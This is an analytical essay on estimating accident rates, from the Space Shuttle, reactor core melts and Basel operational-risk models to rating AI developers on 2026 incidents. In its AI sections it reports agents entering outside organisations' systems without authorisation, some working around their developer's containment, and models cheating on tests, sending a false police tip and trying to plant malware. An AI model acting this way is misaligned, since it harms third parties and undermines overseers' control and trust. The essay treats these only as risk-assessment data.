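Updating on the losses alone would have done little to correct the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. With a gamma prior of shape 0.5, the compromise from the earlier examples, the estimate rises to 1 in 33,000 after Challenger, the 25th flight, and to only 1 in 20,000 after Columbia, the 113th. With the same shape, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 rises to 1 in 50 after Challenger, then falls to 1 in 65 after Columbia. Two disasters may not be enough to correct a prior that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the surprise of the first should have led the managers to discard theirs.

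### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

A panel that reviewed NASA's methods after Challenger recommended a method similar to the one described here. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the panel's report, proposes expressing the long-run fraction of flights lost as a probability curve on a logarithmic scale, and using Bayes' theorem to build the curve from tests, flights and expert judgement. Later estimates were much closer to the record. A 1995 study put the chance of losing a flight between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230, and the models NASA used between 2003 and 2010 put it between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

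Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied NASA's final model to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A press report on the study, reproduced on the space history website collectSPACE, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. On those figures, even the engineers had been about ten times too optimistic.

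The hindsight figures may be too high. If they were right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing 24 flights before its first loss. The model also includes what engineers learned from the two accidents, and people find it hard to regard an accident as improbable once it has happened. The true early risk could well have been nearer 1 in 25 than 1 in 10.

Hamlin found that risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and that large improvements came only after the accidents, once their causes were plain. Two dozen safe flights were some evidence that the Shuttle's failure rate was not extremely high, but they did not lower it. In the late 1990s, to comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%, the only time it increased.

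Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the shuttle's early risk as if neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident had happened, to separate what engineers had missed from what they knew. Just before Challenger, the total risk was about five times what a careful assessment would have found. Some engineers knew about the causes of both accidents, cold seals for Challenger and falling foam for Columbia, but had set their probability far too low.

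Other rockets had similar trouble when they were new. In the first five launches of each of fifteen launch systems, 21 of 75 launches failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early faults. A generic failure rate from mature systems is therefore too low for a new one, here by a factor of about four.

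Benjamin and colleagues turn this history into guidelines for how much to raise a calculated risk before a system's first flight:

| Conditions | Multiply the calculated risk by | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Little time pressure, safety before cost, familiar technology | about 2 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, cost at least equal to safety | about 3 | Atlas |
| Significant time pressure, cost at least equal to safety, new technology | about 5 | Shuttle |
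| Extreme time pressure, cost well above safety, very new technology | up to 10 | Soyuz and Molniya |

These organisational multipliers are unusual because they are drawn from actual failures. But each row comes from one family of rockets, so nobody can tell how much of the factor of 10 is due to Soviet management and how much to new technology. The first row is cautious, since the analysis behind it found almost no hidden risk in Delta. The multipliers are meant only for a risk that analysts have calculated from known causes, not for an industry's accident count, which already includes accidents from unknown causes.

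### Reactor core melts

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that there would be one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in the 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. With so few accidents, the 95% interval runs from one in 24,000 to one in 1,700 and just includes the prediction. The Reactor Safety Study was about American reactors, which have had one core melt in roughly 4,300 reactor-years. If the prediction was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that many reactor-years was 19%.

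Many later assessments of individual plants give far lower figures, which fit the worldwide record badly. Japanese plants that restarted after Fukushima generally report figures between one in 100,000 and one in a million per reactor-year. If the rate were one in 100,000 at every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more core melt accidents by 2012 would have been about one in 2,000. Testing such a figure directly would take 300,000 reactor-years, or nearly 700 years with the roughly 440 reactors now running.

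After Fukushima, several statisticians estimated the accident rate from past accidents instead of plant models. Their answers depend on what they count. Counting the three damaged cores at Fukushima separately gives five core melts, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. A wider definition of core damage gives eight, or one per 1,900. Fukushima counts once in an estimate of how often accidents happen, but three times in an estimate of the expected number of ruined reactors. Because one tsunami caused all three melts, an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

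Counting less serious events also gives more data. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures events by their cost in dollars instead of their score on the official severity scale, which gives more than three times as many accidents to analyse. As is usual with broad reference classes, the estimates become more precise but less relevant, because an expensive event may not have come close to a core meltdown.

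Defenders of the plant assessments reply that the historical record describes reactors nobody would build today. Chernobyl's design had serious flaws that Western reactors did not share, and American plants redesigned their control rooms after Three Mile Island. There is some evidence of improvement. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, an article for the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility, reports that events costing over $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl. But their frequency has stayed roughly constant since then, which counts against the claim that reactors keep getting safer.

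A more basic problem with excluding accidents whose causes have been fixed is that the estimated rate will always be near zero, because the industry fixes the cause of each accident afterwards. An analyst who did this in 1985 would have excluded Three Mile Island and been unprepared for Chernobyl a year later. It is fairer to give older accidents less weight, with a half-life chosen in advance.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that many assessments never claimed to cover everything. Older ones often considered only faults inside the plant, leaving out earthquakes and floods. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar point about the Reactor Safety Study. It left out the poor control room instruments that turned a fault at Three Mile Island into a core melt, and the deliberate actions by operators that led to Chernobyl were beyond the scope of risk analysis at the time. That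 leaves only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk, which gives a rate of one in 15,000, close to the study's one in 20,000. But a single accident can't confirm a rate, and some people would say that the tsunami risk was underappreciated too. Either way, a figure that leaves out some risks isn't comparable with a regulator's limit on the total risk.

A worldwide average also can't show that the estimate for a particular plant is wrong. Suppose 90% of reactor-years have a rate of one in 100,000 and the other 10% have a rate of one in 500. The average is then one in 4,800, close to the observed rate, even though the low estimates are right for nine reactors in ten. This would defend the assessments only if assessors could tell from them beforehand which plants were in the high-rate 10%.

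For reactors, the error was mainly in the first level of the method. The chains of events left out some of the ways in which cores melted, and no multiplier for management could have added the missing ones.

### The Basel advanced measurement approach

Banking has come closer than any other industry to applying the whole method to individual organisations. Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, set rules for how much capital banks must hold against losses. The rules covered operational risk for the first time. This is the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from external events, and it includes fraud, computer breakdowns and legal settlements. Cornwell, Bilson and colleagues (2023), in *Modernising operational risk management in financial institutions via data-driven causal factors analysis*, cite average losses of A$36.7 billion a year since 2016, reported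 by more than 100 banks and insurers.

The simplest of the Basel rules required capital equal to 15% of a bank's gross income. Banks with their supervisor's permission could use the advanced measurement approach instead, and calculate the figure with a model of their own. The model had to use four ingredients, which match the parts of the two-level method closely:

| Ingredient | Its counterpart in the two-level method |
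|---|---|
| Losses at other banks | Generic rate |
| Scenarios from experts | Expert elicitation |
| Business environment and internal control factors | Organisational multiplier |
| The bank's own losses, normally over at least five years | Observed record |

A typical model divided losses by business line and type of event, for example external fraud in retail banking. For each combination, it used one distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for their size. It then simulated many thousands of years to find the total annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000, and this amount was the capital requirement. The statistician Pavel Shevchenko and others developed Bayesian versions, in which industry data and expert opinion set a gamma prior for the frequency of losses and the bank's own loss count updated it.

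Nobody could test the result, because each bank had only five or ten years of data. If an event has a yearly probability of one in 1,000, it takes 3,000 bank-years of data to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The data could not settle the answer either. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above €1 million, and the chance that such a loss exceeds €x million is x^(−α), a common shape for large losses. The loss it would exceed once in 1,000 years is then about

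€1 million × 10,000^(1 ÷ α)

If 50 losses over five years give an estimate of 1.3 for α, the formula gives a capital requirement of €1.2 billion. But 50 losses determine α only to within about 0.36 either way, and over that range the requirement runs from €0.26 billion to €18 billion. External losses and scenarios can narrow the range, but the requirement then depends on which outside losses the bank considers relevant and which scenarios its experts can imagine.

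The control factors had the same weakness as other audits, and the further problem that banks largely graded themselves. Cornwell and colleagues describe the usual tool, a self-assessment in which risk staff meet, normally once a year, to judge how likely each risk is and how well the controls work. They say the results depend on the assessors' own experience and that changes of assessor make trends unreliable. Banks had no accident data from which to work out how much a poor grade should add to their losses.

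Banks also had a reason to prefer low estimates, because capital is expensive. In a survey by the Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes the capital rules, the typical bank with an approved model in 2008 held about 11% of gross income against operational risk, compared with 15% under the simplest rule. The gap doesn't prove that the models were too lenient, because well-run banks may have been more likely to seek approval, and a bank whose model gave a high figure had little reason to apply.

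The Committee proposed withdrawing the approach in 2016 and did so in its reform of December 2017. Its reasons were that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied so widely that their figures were not comparable, which had damaged confidence in reported capital ratios. It did not claim to have shown that the forecasts were wrong. The replacement is a formula that multiplies an amount based on the bank's size and income, B, by an internal loss multiplier:

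internal loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

Here e is about 2.718 and L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. The multiplier is 0.54 for a bank with no losses, 1 if L equals B, and 2.1 if L is ten times B. The formula keeps a generic figure and the bank's own record but drops the expert scenarios and the control factors. The Committee also let countries fix the multiplier at 1. The European Union and Britain have done so, and a bank's loss record no longer affects this requirement there.

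Shevchenko, Gareth Peters and two co-authors defended internal models in 2016, after the Committee announced its proposal. They argued that the new formula responded poorly to differences in risk, could give unstable results, and could require more capital from a merged bank than from the two banks before they merged. They recommended standardising the models instead of abolishing them. Tighter rules would have removed much of the variation due to modelling choices. They are also right that a formula without control factors doesn't lower a bank's capital requirement for improving its controls until its losses fall. But applying the same rules to 50 losses would still leave the wide range in the example above, and banks would still be assessing their own controls.

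These estimates failed mostly because the banks' records were too short for the extreme percentile that regulators wanted, and because the banks chose the inputs and gained from a low result. Regulators could have asked for a quantity that was easier to check, such as the expected number of losses above €1 million next year. Cornwell and colleagues take a similar approach in their model for an Australian insurer. It would predict the probability of a loss event from everyday operating data and rely less on expert opinion than earlier Bayesian models of banks.

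## What there is to rate AI developers with

Banks had years of loss records, and their regulators still gave up on estimates for individual banks. An analyst who wants to rate a developer of advanced AI, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, has less to work with. By late 2026 there were two large expert surveys, a twice-yearly safety index and several risk models, but none was designed to estimate how likely one company is to have a serious failure in the following year. There is also no agreed method to use. The European Union's code of practice asks AI developers for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems.

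### What counts as a failure

Lawmakers, companies and researchers set very different thresholds for a serious event. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) both surveyed experts, and also had to define a serious event.

| Definition | People harmed | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | one death | serious harm to property, no figure |
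| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | at least 50 deaths | $100 billion |
| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| MIT, "catastrophic" | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |
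| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | more than 10% of the world's population dead within five years | none |

The thresholds range from one death to more than 800 million. They also weigh deaths against money differently. Dividing each dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million for California, $2 billion for the Forecasting Research Institute's harm event and $100,000 for MIT. An AI accident would therefore usually reach the institute's threshold through deaths and MIT's through money. MIT's definition also includes harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and observers could easily disagree about whether that had happened.

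California's SB 53 covers only certain routes to harm, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The institute's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Many of those errors would fall outside the law's definition, regardless of how many people they killed.

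Companies' safety frameworks mostly define dangerous capabilities rather than harmful events. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds developers had published by January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies based theirs on model capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Meta started from outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. xAI relied on a policy of refusing harmful requests, and Nvidia and Cohere had no cyber threshold.

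A model that crosses one of these thresholds has become more hazardous, as a site does when it installs a bigger chlorine tank, but nothing has failed yet. Many of the thresholds also depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significantly". Magic, a small developer, came closest to setting a numerical threshold. A model crosses it by making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure.

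The definition also has to specify whether misuse by customers counts as the developer's failure. In 2025 a criminal with little technical skill used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month. Later that year a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude carry out 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. If misuse counts, both were failures of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's record for the year looks much better if only the developer's own accidents count, because then neither was a failure.

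### Years, training runs or hours

American aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes that an aircraft flies continuously. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit is one failure in about 333,000 years.

AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight hour. The obvious candidates are developer-years, large training runs and agent-hours, meaning hours that AI systems spend carrying out tasks on their own. Suppose three fictional developers have these records over two years:

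| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Large training runs | 30 | 5 | 8 |
| Agent-hours, in millions | 600 | 200 | 40 |
| Incidents per year | **3** | 1.5 | 1 |
| Incidents per training run | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.25 |
| Incidents per 100 million agent-hours | 1 | 1.5 | **5** |

Each of the three developers ranks worst on a different measure. The right measure depends on the kind of failure. Developer-years suit theft, because thieves could steal a trained model on any day. Training runs suit failures during training, and agent-hours suit accidents and misuse after deployment.

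Agent-hours look most like flight hours, but they are less independent. One fault can affect a thousand copies of a model at once, whereas aircraft usually crash one at a time. An hour of a capable agent with access to a company's network is also more dangerous than an hour of a weak one that answers emails. Outsiders can count years and model releases, but they need the developer's help to count agent-hours.

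The choice affects forecasts as well as rankings. If a developer's agent-hours triple next year and its rate per hour stays the same, the expected number of incidents triples too. An analyst who counts in developer-years would predict no change. A developer with a low rate per hour can also still have many incidents if its agents run for enough hours. If all three developers carry on as before, A will probably have the most incidents next year, even though it is the safest per hour.

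### What the expert surveys found

MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which panellists revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that governments and companies add no new precautions and once assuming they add cost-effective ones. Without new precautions, the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective precautions, it stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24.

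The overall chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 depends on how the 18 risks are related, which these figures do not show. It would be 85% or more if the risks were independent, but could be close to the highest single figure if they all described the same few events. The averages may also be too high, because one of the five answer options was a catastrophe and because a few very high answers can raise a mean.

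Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Its summary omits the number of participants. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031.

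MIT's panel gave each of 18 separate risks more than half that probability, a year earlier and with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. Unless those risks overlap almost completely, the two panels disagree widely about how dangerous the next few years are. MIT's panel also counted intangible harms, which may explain part of the gap.

For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the institute's median expert gave:

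| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the probability by five in the long run and by more than twelve before 2030. A generic rate for AI developers could therefore be out of date as soon as a new model appears, whereas one for chlorine tanks can be used for a decade because a tank's danger changes little from year to year.

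The survey also shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

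### Dividing the world's risk among developers

Both groups of researchers asked about the world as a whole, not about any one company, but the institute's answers can be converted into a worldwide rate. A 62% chance over the 24.5 years to the end of 2050 corresponds to −ln(0.38) ÷ 24.5, or about 0.04 major harm events a year.

To get a rate per developer-year, the analyst has to divide this figure among developers. An equal split among nine large developers gives each 0.0044 a year. Splitting by agent-hours gives 0.016 to a developer with 40% of the total and 0.0008 to one with 2%. These last two rates differ by a factor of 20, although the split uses no information about how either company is run.

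Both splits assume that every event belongs to one of the nine. But a hospital or an army might cause a disaster by misusing a model that worked as intended, and some systems, such as self-driving cars, come from other companies. If only half of the events are a large developer's failure, all the rates above halve. Several of MIT's risks, including inequality, weak regulation and the race between developers, cannot be any single company's failure. MIT's experts held general-purpose developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, but this judgement about duties is little help in predicting which company will cause an accident.

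Dividing the rate among developers also fails to account for substitution. Suppose attackers would use whichever of three equally capable models they could get. Each developer gets a third of the rate, yet shutting one down would prevent no attacks. The divided rate is therefore a way to share out blame, and it can badly overstate what one developer's precautions would achieve.

### Safety indices

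The closest thing to an audit score is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, collects public documents and sends the companies a questionnaire. Seven experts then grade each company from A+ to F in six domains, covering 37 indicators that they weight as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades. The July 2026 results, with three of the six domains, were:

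| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
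| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers grade against an absolute standard, whereas an organisational multiplier compares a company with a typical one. The average score is about 1.3, a D+, so an analyst would have to give that score a multiplier of 1 and set the multipliers for other scores relative to it.

How companies rank also depends on the domain. Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Meta on current harms but worse on risk assessment. Information sharing has the most indicators, ten of the 37, although a company that publishes everything can still have an accident. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for its military work. That criticism belongs in a forecast if civilian deaths in an AI-assisted strike count as a serious failure, but otherwise it is weak evidence about the chance of one.

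The four lowest-scoring companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the questionnaire, according to an AFP report published by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Their scores may be low because secretive companies are worse run, or because reviewers gave low grades where they had little evidence. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. Since the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, outsiders cannot check how far the seven reviewers agreed. This is a serious gap, given how much the choice of reviewers seemed to matter in the nuclear industry.

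SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies' published policies cover the standard steps of risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The institute's 2026 index ranks these five companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Both groups of raters read many of the same documents and judged them similarly, which does not show that either rating measures danger.

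Nobody has shown that either rating predicts incidents. With nine companies, a correlation would have to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant, far above any found in the studies of safety climate. Disclosure also distorts the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that recorded AI incidents were rising while developers' transparency fell in 2025. Companies that disclose more get better grades and have more of their incidents recorded, so the two could rise together. The institute that grades the companies stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, shortly before the two top-scoring companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures could mean that its index failed, or that these companies run the most agents and look hardest for problems.

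Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one set of tests, which the security company Gray Swan launched in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of tests, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. An analyst would have to decide which models and faults matter most to turn such results into a company's multiplier. The tests also don't assess the people who decide whether to release a model that did badly.

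### Risk models and where management could enter

SaferAI's researchers have also built the most detailed method for putting numbers on AI risk, the one that splits a cyberattack into parts for experts to judge. Murray and colleagues choose scenarios, split them into parts, and estimate the damage without AI. They then choose indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and ask experts how much a model with that score would change each part. Combining the answers gives an estimate such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

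None of the parts describes the developer, but one of them could. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each success costs $1 million, and 2% succeed without AI. A new model would raise the success rate to 5%. One developer's safeguards turn away 90% of the attackers, and another's turn away only 50%.

| | Success rate | Yearly damage | Damage due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | $20 million | |
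| Safeguards stop 90% | 2.3% | $23 million | $3 million |
| Safeguards stop 50% | 3.5% | $35 million | $15 million |

The second developer's model adds five times as much damage as the first's, but total damage is only about 1.5 times as high. An organisational multiplier should therefore apply only to the damage that the model adds. Applying it to the total would hold developers responsible for crimes that would have happened anyway.

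Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for cyber risk and use phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages, as their example. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. New evidence about one item changes the probabilities of the others. Management could be another item. Suppose a developer's monitoring is equally likely to be good or poor, and the monthly chance of a large phishing campaign using its model is 1% with good monitoring and 5% with poor monitoring. The overall chance is then 3%. Suppose also that outside testers would get past the safeguards 20% of the time under good monitoring and 80% under poor monitoring. If they succeed, the probability of poor monitoring rises from 50% to 80%, and the monthly chance of a campaign rises from 3% to 4.2%.

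The tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. In their review of the field, Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Rasmussen's team used for reactors, to AI in 2025. They do not start from a list of known accidents. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. For likelihood, Murray and colleagues quote this formula from their work:

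P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

A developer's management would mostly affect the middle term, for example through checks on who can use the model. The results are broad bands instead of exact probabilities, which avoids false precision but hides differences between companies. If each band covers a factor of ten, a developer with twice the usual risk would fall in a higher band only about 30% of the time.

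### The objection that AI has no reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject probability estimates for the most extreme risk, human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but AI has no such theory. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters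 put it near zero.

They argue that a good track record does not help either, because it hardly shows whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every probability exactly and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. It would be similarly hard to show that an organisation had exaggerated developers' risks. If it estimated 0.0044 major harm events per developer-year, nine developers would have to go 75 years without one before the rate looked too high.

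Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Their case is convincing for extinction but much weaker for a data breach or an agent that breaks into another company's computers, since such events have already happened and resemble ordinary computer security incidents. Their asteroid example suggests that small AI incidents might help to predict large ones. But the same physics governs small and large asteroids, and nobody has shown that small and large AI failures share their causes.

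Risk modellers reply that experts do not have to estimate how likely a whole catastrophe is. Someone who cannot say how likely a disastrous cyberattack is may still know how often criminals get past a login page. Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates show where experts disagree and can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and none appears, modellers will have to revise it.

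This answers part of the objection. Narrow questions are easier to judge, but experts may agree on every one and still disagree about how to combine them. If AI doubles the success rate of an attack, attacks become more profitable and the number of attackers may triple, in which case damage would rise sixfold. A model that treats the number of attackers as independent of the success rate would predict only a doubling. This is another reason to ask the experts for the total as well. Splitting up the question also cannot help with an event that nobody has thought of.

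### Writing scenarios before pricing them

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from that last problem. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who uses only the first kind will underestimate the risk. They therefore propose that one team write detailed scenarios, that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each, and that both repeat the exercise regularly. The separation matters because people who have spent weeks making a disaster plausible may come to think it likely.

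The precedent comes from terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction, and asks what they would have to pay. This shows that insurers can estimate the losses from an event that has never happened. The government does not ask them how likely the attack is, and likelihood is the harder part of rating AI developers.

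Carpenter and his co-authors support the proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. In the model, more scenarios give better estimates, but in practice they could also just give higher ones. If underwriters are reluctant to give any vivid scenario a probability below one in 1,000 a year, ten scenarios add up to about 1% a year and fifty to about 5%, even if the last forty are variations on the first ten. The scenarios must therefore not overlap.

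Two teams writing scenarios independently could also give a rough estimate of how many are missing, much as gas detector logs revealed unreported leaks. If one team writes 30 scenarios, the other writes 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12), of which the teams have found 38. The true number is probably higher, because writers who read the same books will miss the same scenarios.

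This approach is better than the expert surveys for rating a single developer. Writers can set a scenario inside a named company, with its actual release process and security team, and underwriters can price the same scenario for several companies. The ratio of the prices for two companies is then a direct estimate of how much their management matters for that failure, though it still depends on the underwriters' judgement.

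## A worked rating of an AI developer on the incidents of 2026

For one kind of AI failure, analysts have a record of real incidents to check their estimates against, which underwriters pricing imagined scenarios lack. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all admitted that their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The developers were training or testing the agents at the time, so there is no need to decide whether misuse by a customer counts. An entry counts here if an agent that a developer runs for its own purposes gets past a system's access controls without the owner's consent.

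### The confirmed cases

*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) covers all four companies up to 24 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) adds a case of entry into a government website. The Romanian news report *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul) describes another case, of entry into an organisation's internal system.

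| Developer | Date of entry | Made public | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
| OpenAI | June | October | An unnamed organisation |
| OpenAI | June | October | An unnamed government website |
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
| Anthropic | before 30 July | 30 July | Three unnamed organisations, in three incidents |
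| Google | May | 18 September | Three unnamed companies, in one test |
| Meta | before 5 August | 5 August | One unnamed company |

The two unnamed OpenAI cases are the least certain entries in the table, because newspapers may already have reported one of them under the organisation's name.

The table leaves out many incidents because they don't meet the definition. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's agents tried, apparently without success, to breach a university library in New Mexico, a public data site and an Australian health agency in May and June. Agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, but anyone may edit it (Fortune, 2026). Another OpenAI agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a public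 form, and another tried to trick a software maintainer into accepting malware.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint cites further incidents involving the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. No court has tested these allegations, so the table leaves them out too.

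### How the count depends on the rule

Google's agents entered three companies during one test, which an analyst could count as one event or three. The Hugging Face case can also be counted in more than one way. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, says the agents also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

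Four reasonable rules give these counts:

| What the analyst counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or tasks that led to an entry | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside parties entered | at least 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tests or tasks that led to an entry or an attempt | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Entries by agents that had escaped their developer's containment | at least 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

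Google ties with Meta under the first rule and with Anthropic under the second. The zeros in the last row rely on the companies' own explanations. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed misconfigured test environments that were connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents worked around the restrictions on them.

Counting tests or tasks suits the updating formula best, because intrusions into three companies during one test are not three independent events. The number of companies still matters as a measure of the event's severity. Including attempts would make the count depend partly on luck, since outsiders rarely hear about those that fail.

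### From a count to a yearly rate

The prior, escalation probabilities, half-life and detection shares below are illustrative and are not estimates for a real company.

Suppose the analyst uses a gamma prior with a shape of 1 and a rate of 5, which has a mean of 0.2 events a year and is equivalent to five developer-years of data. Every developer starts from the same prior, with a multiplier of 1, because nobody has shown that a safety index predicts incidents. After one year with k events, the posterior mean is (1 + k) ÷ 6 events a year.

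| Events in one year | Mean yearly rate | 90% range | Chance of at least one event next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.79 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.23 to 1.3 | 46% |

Google's single test therefore gives a rate of 0.33 if the analyst counts tests and twice that, 0.67, if the analyst counts companies.

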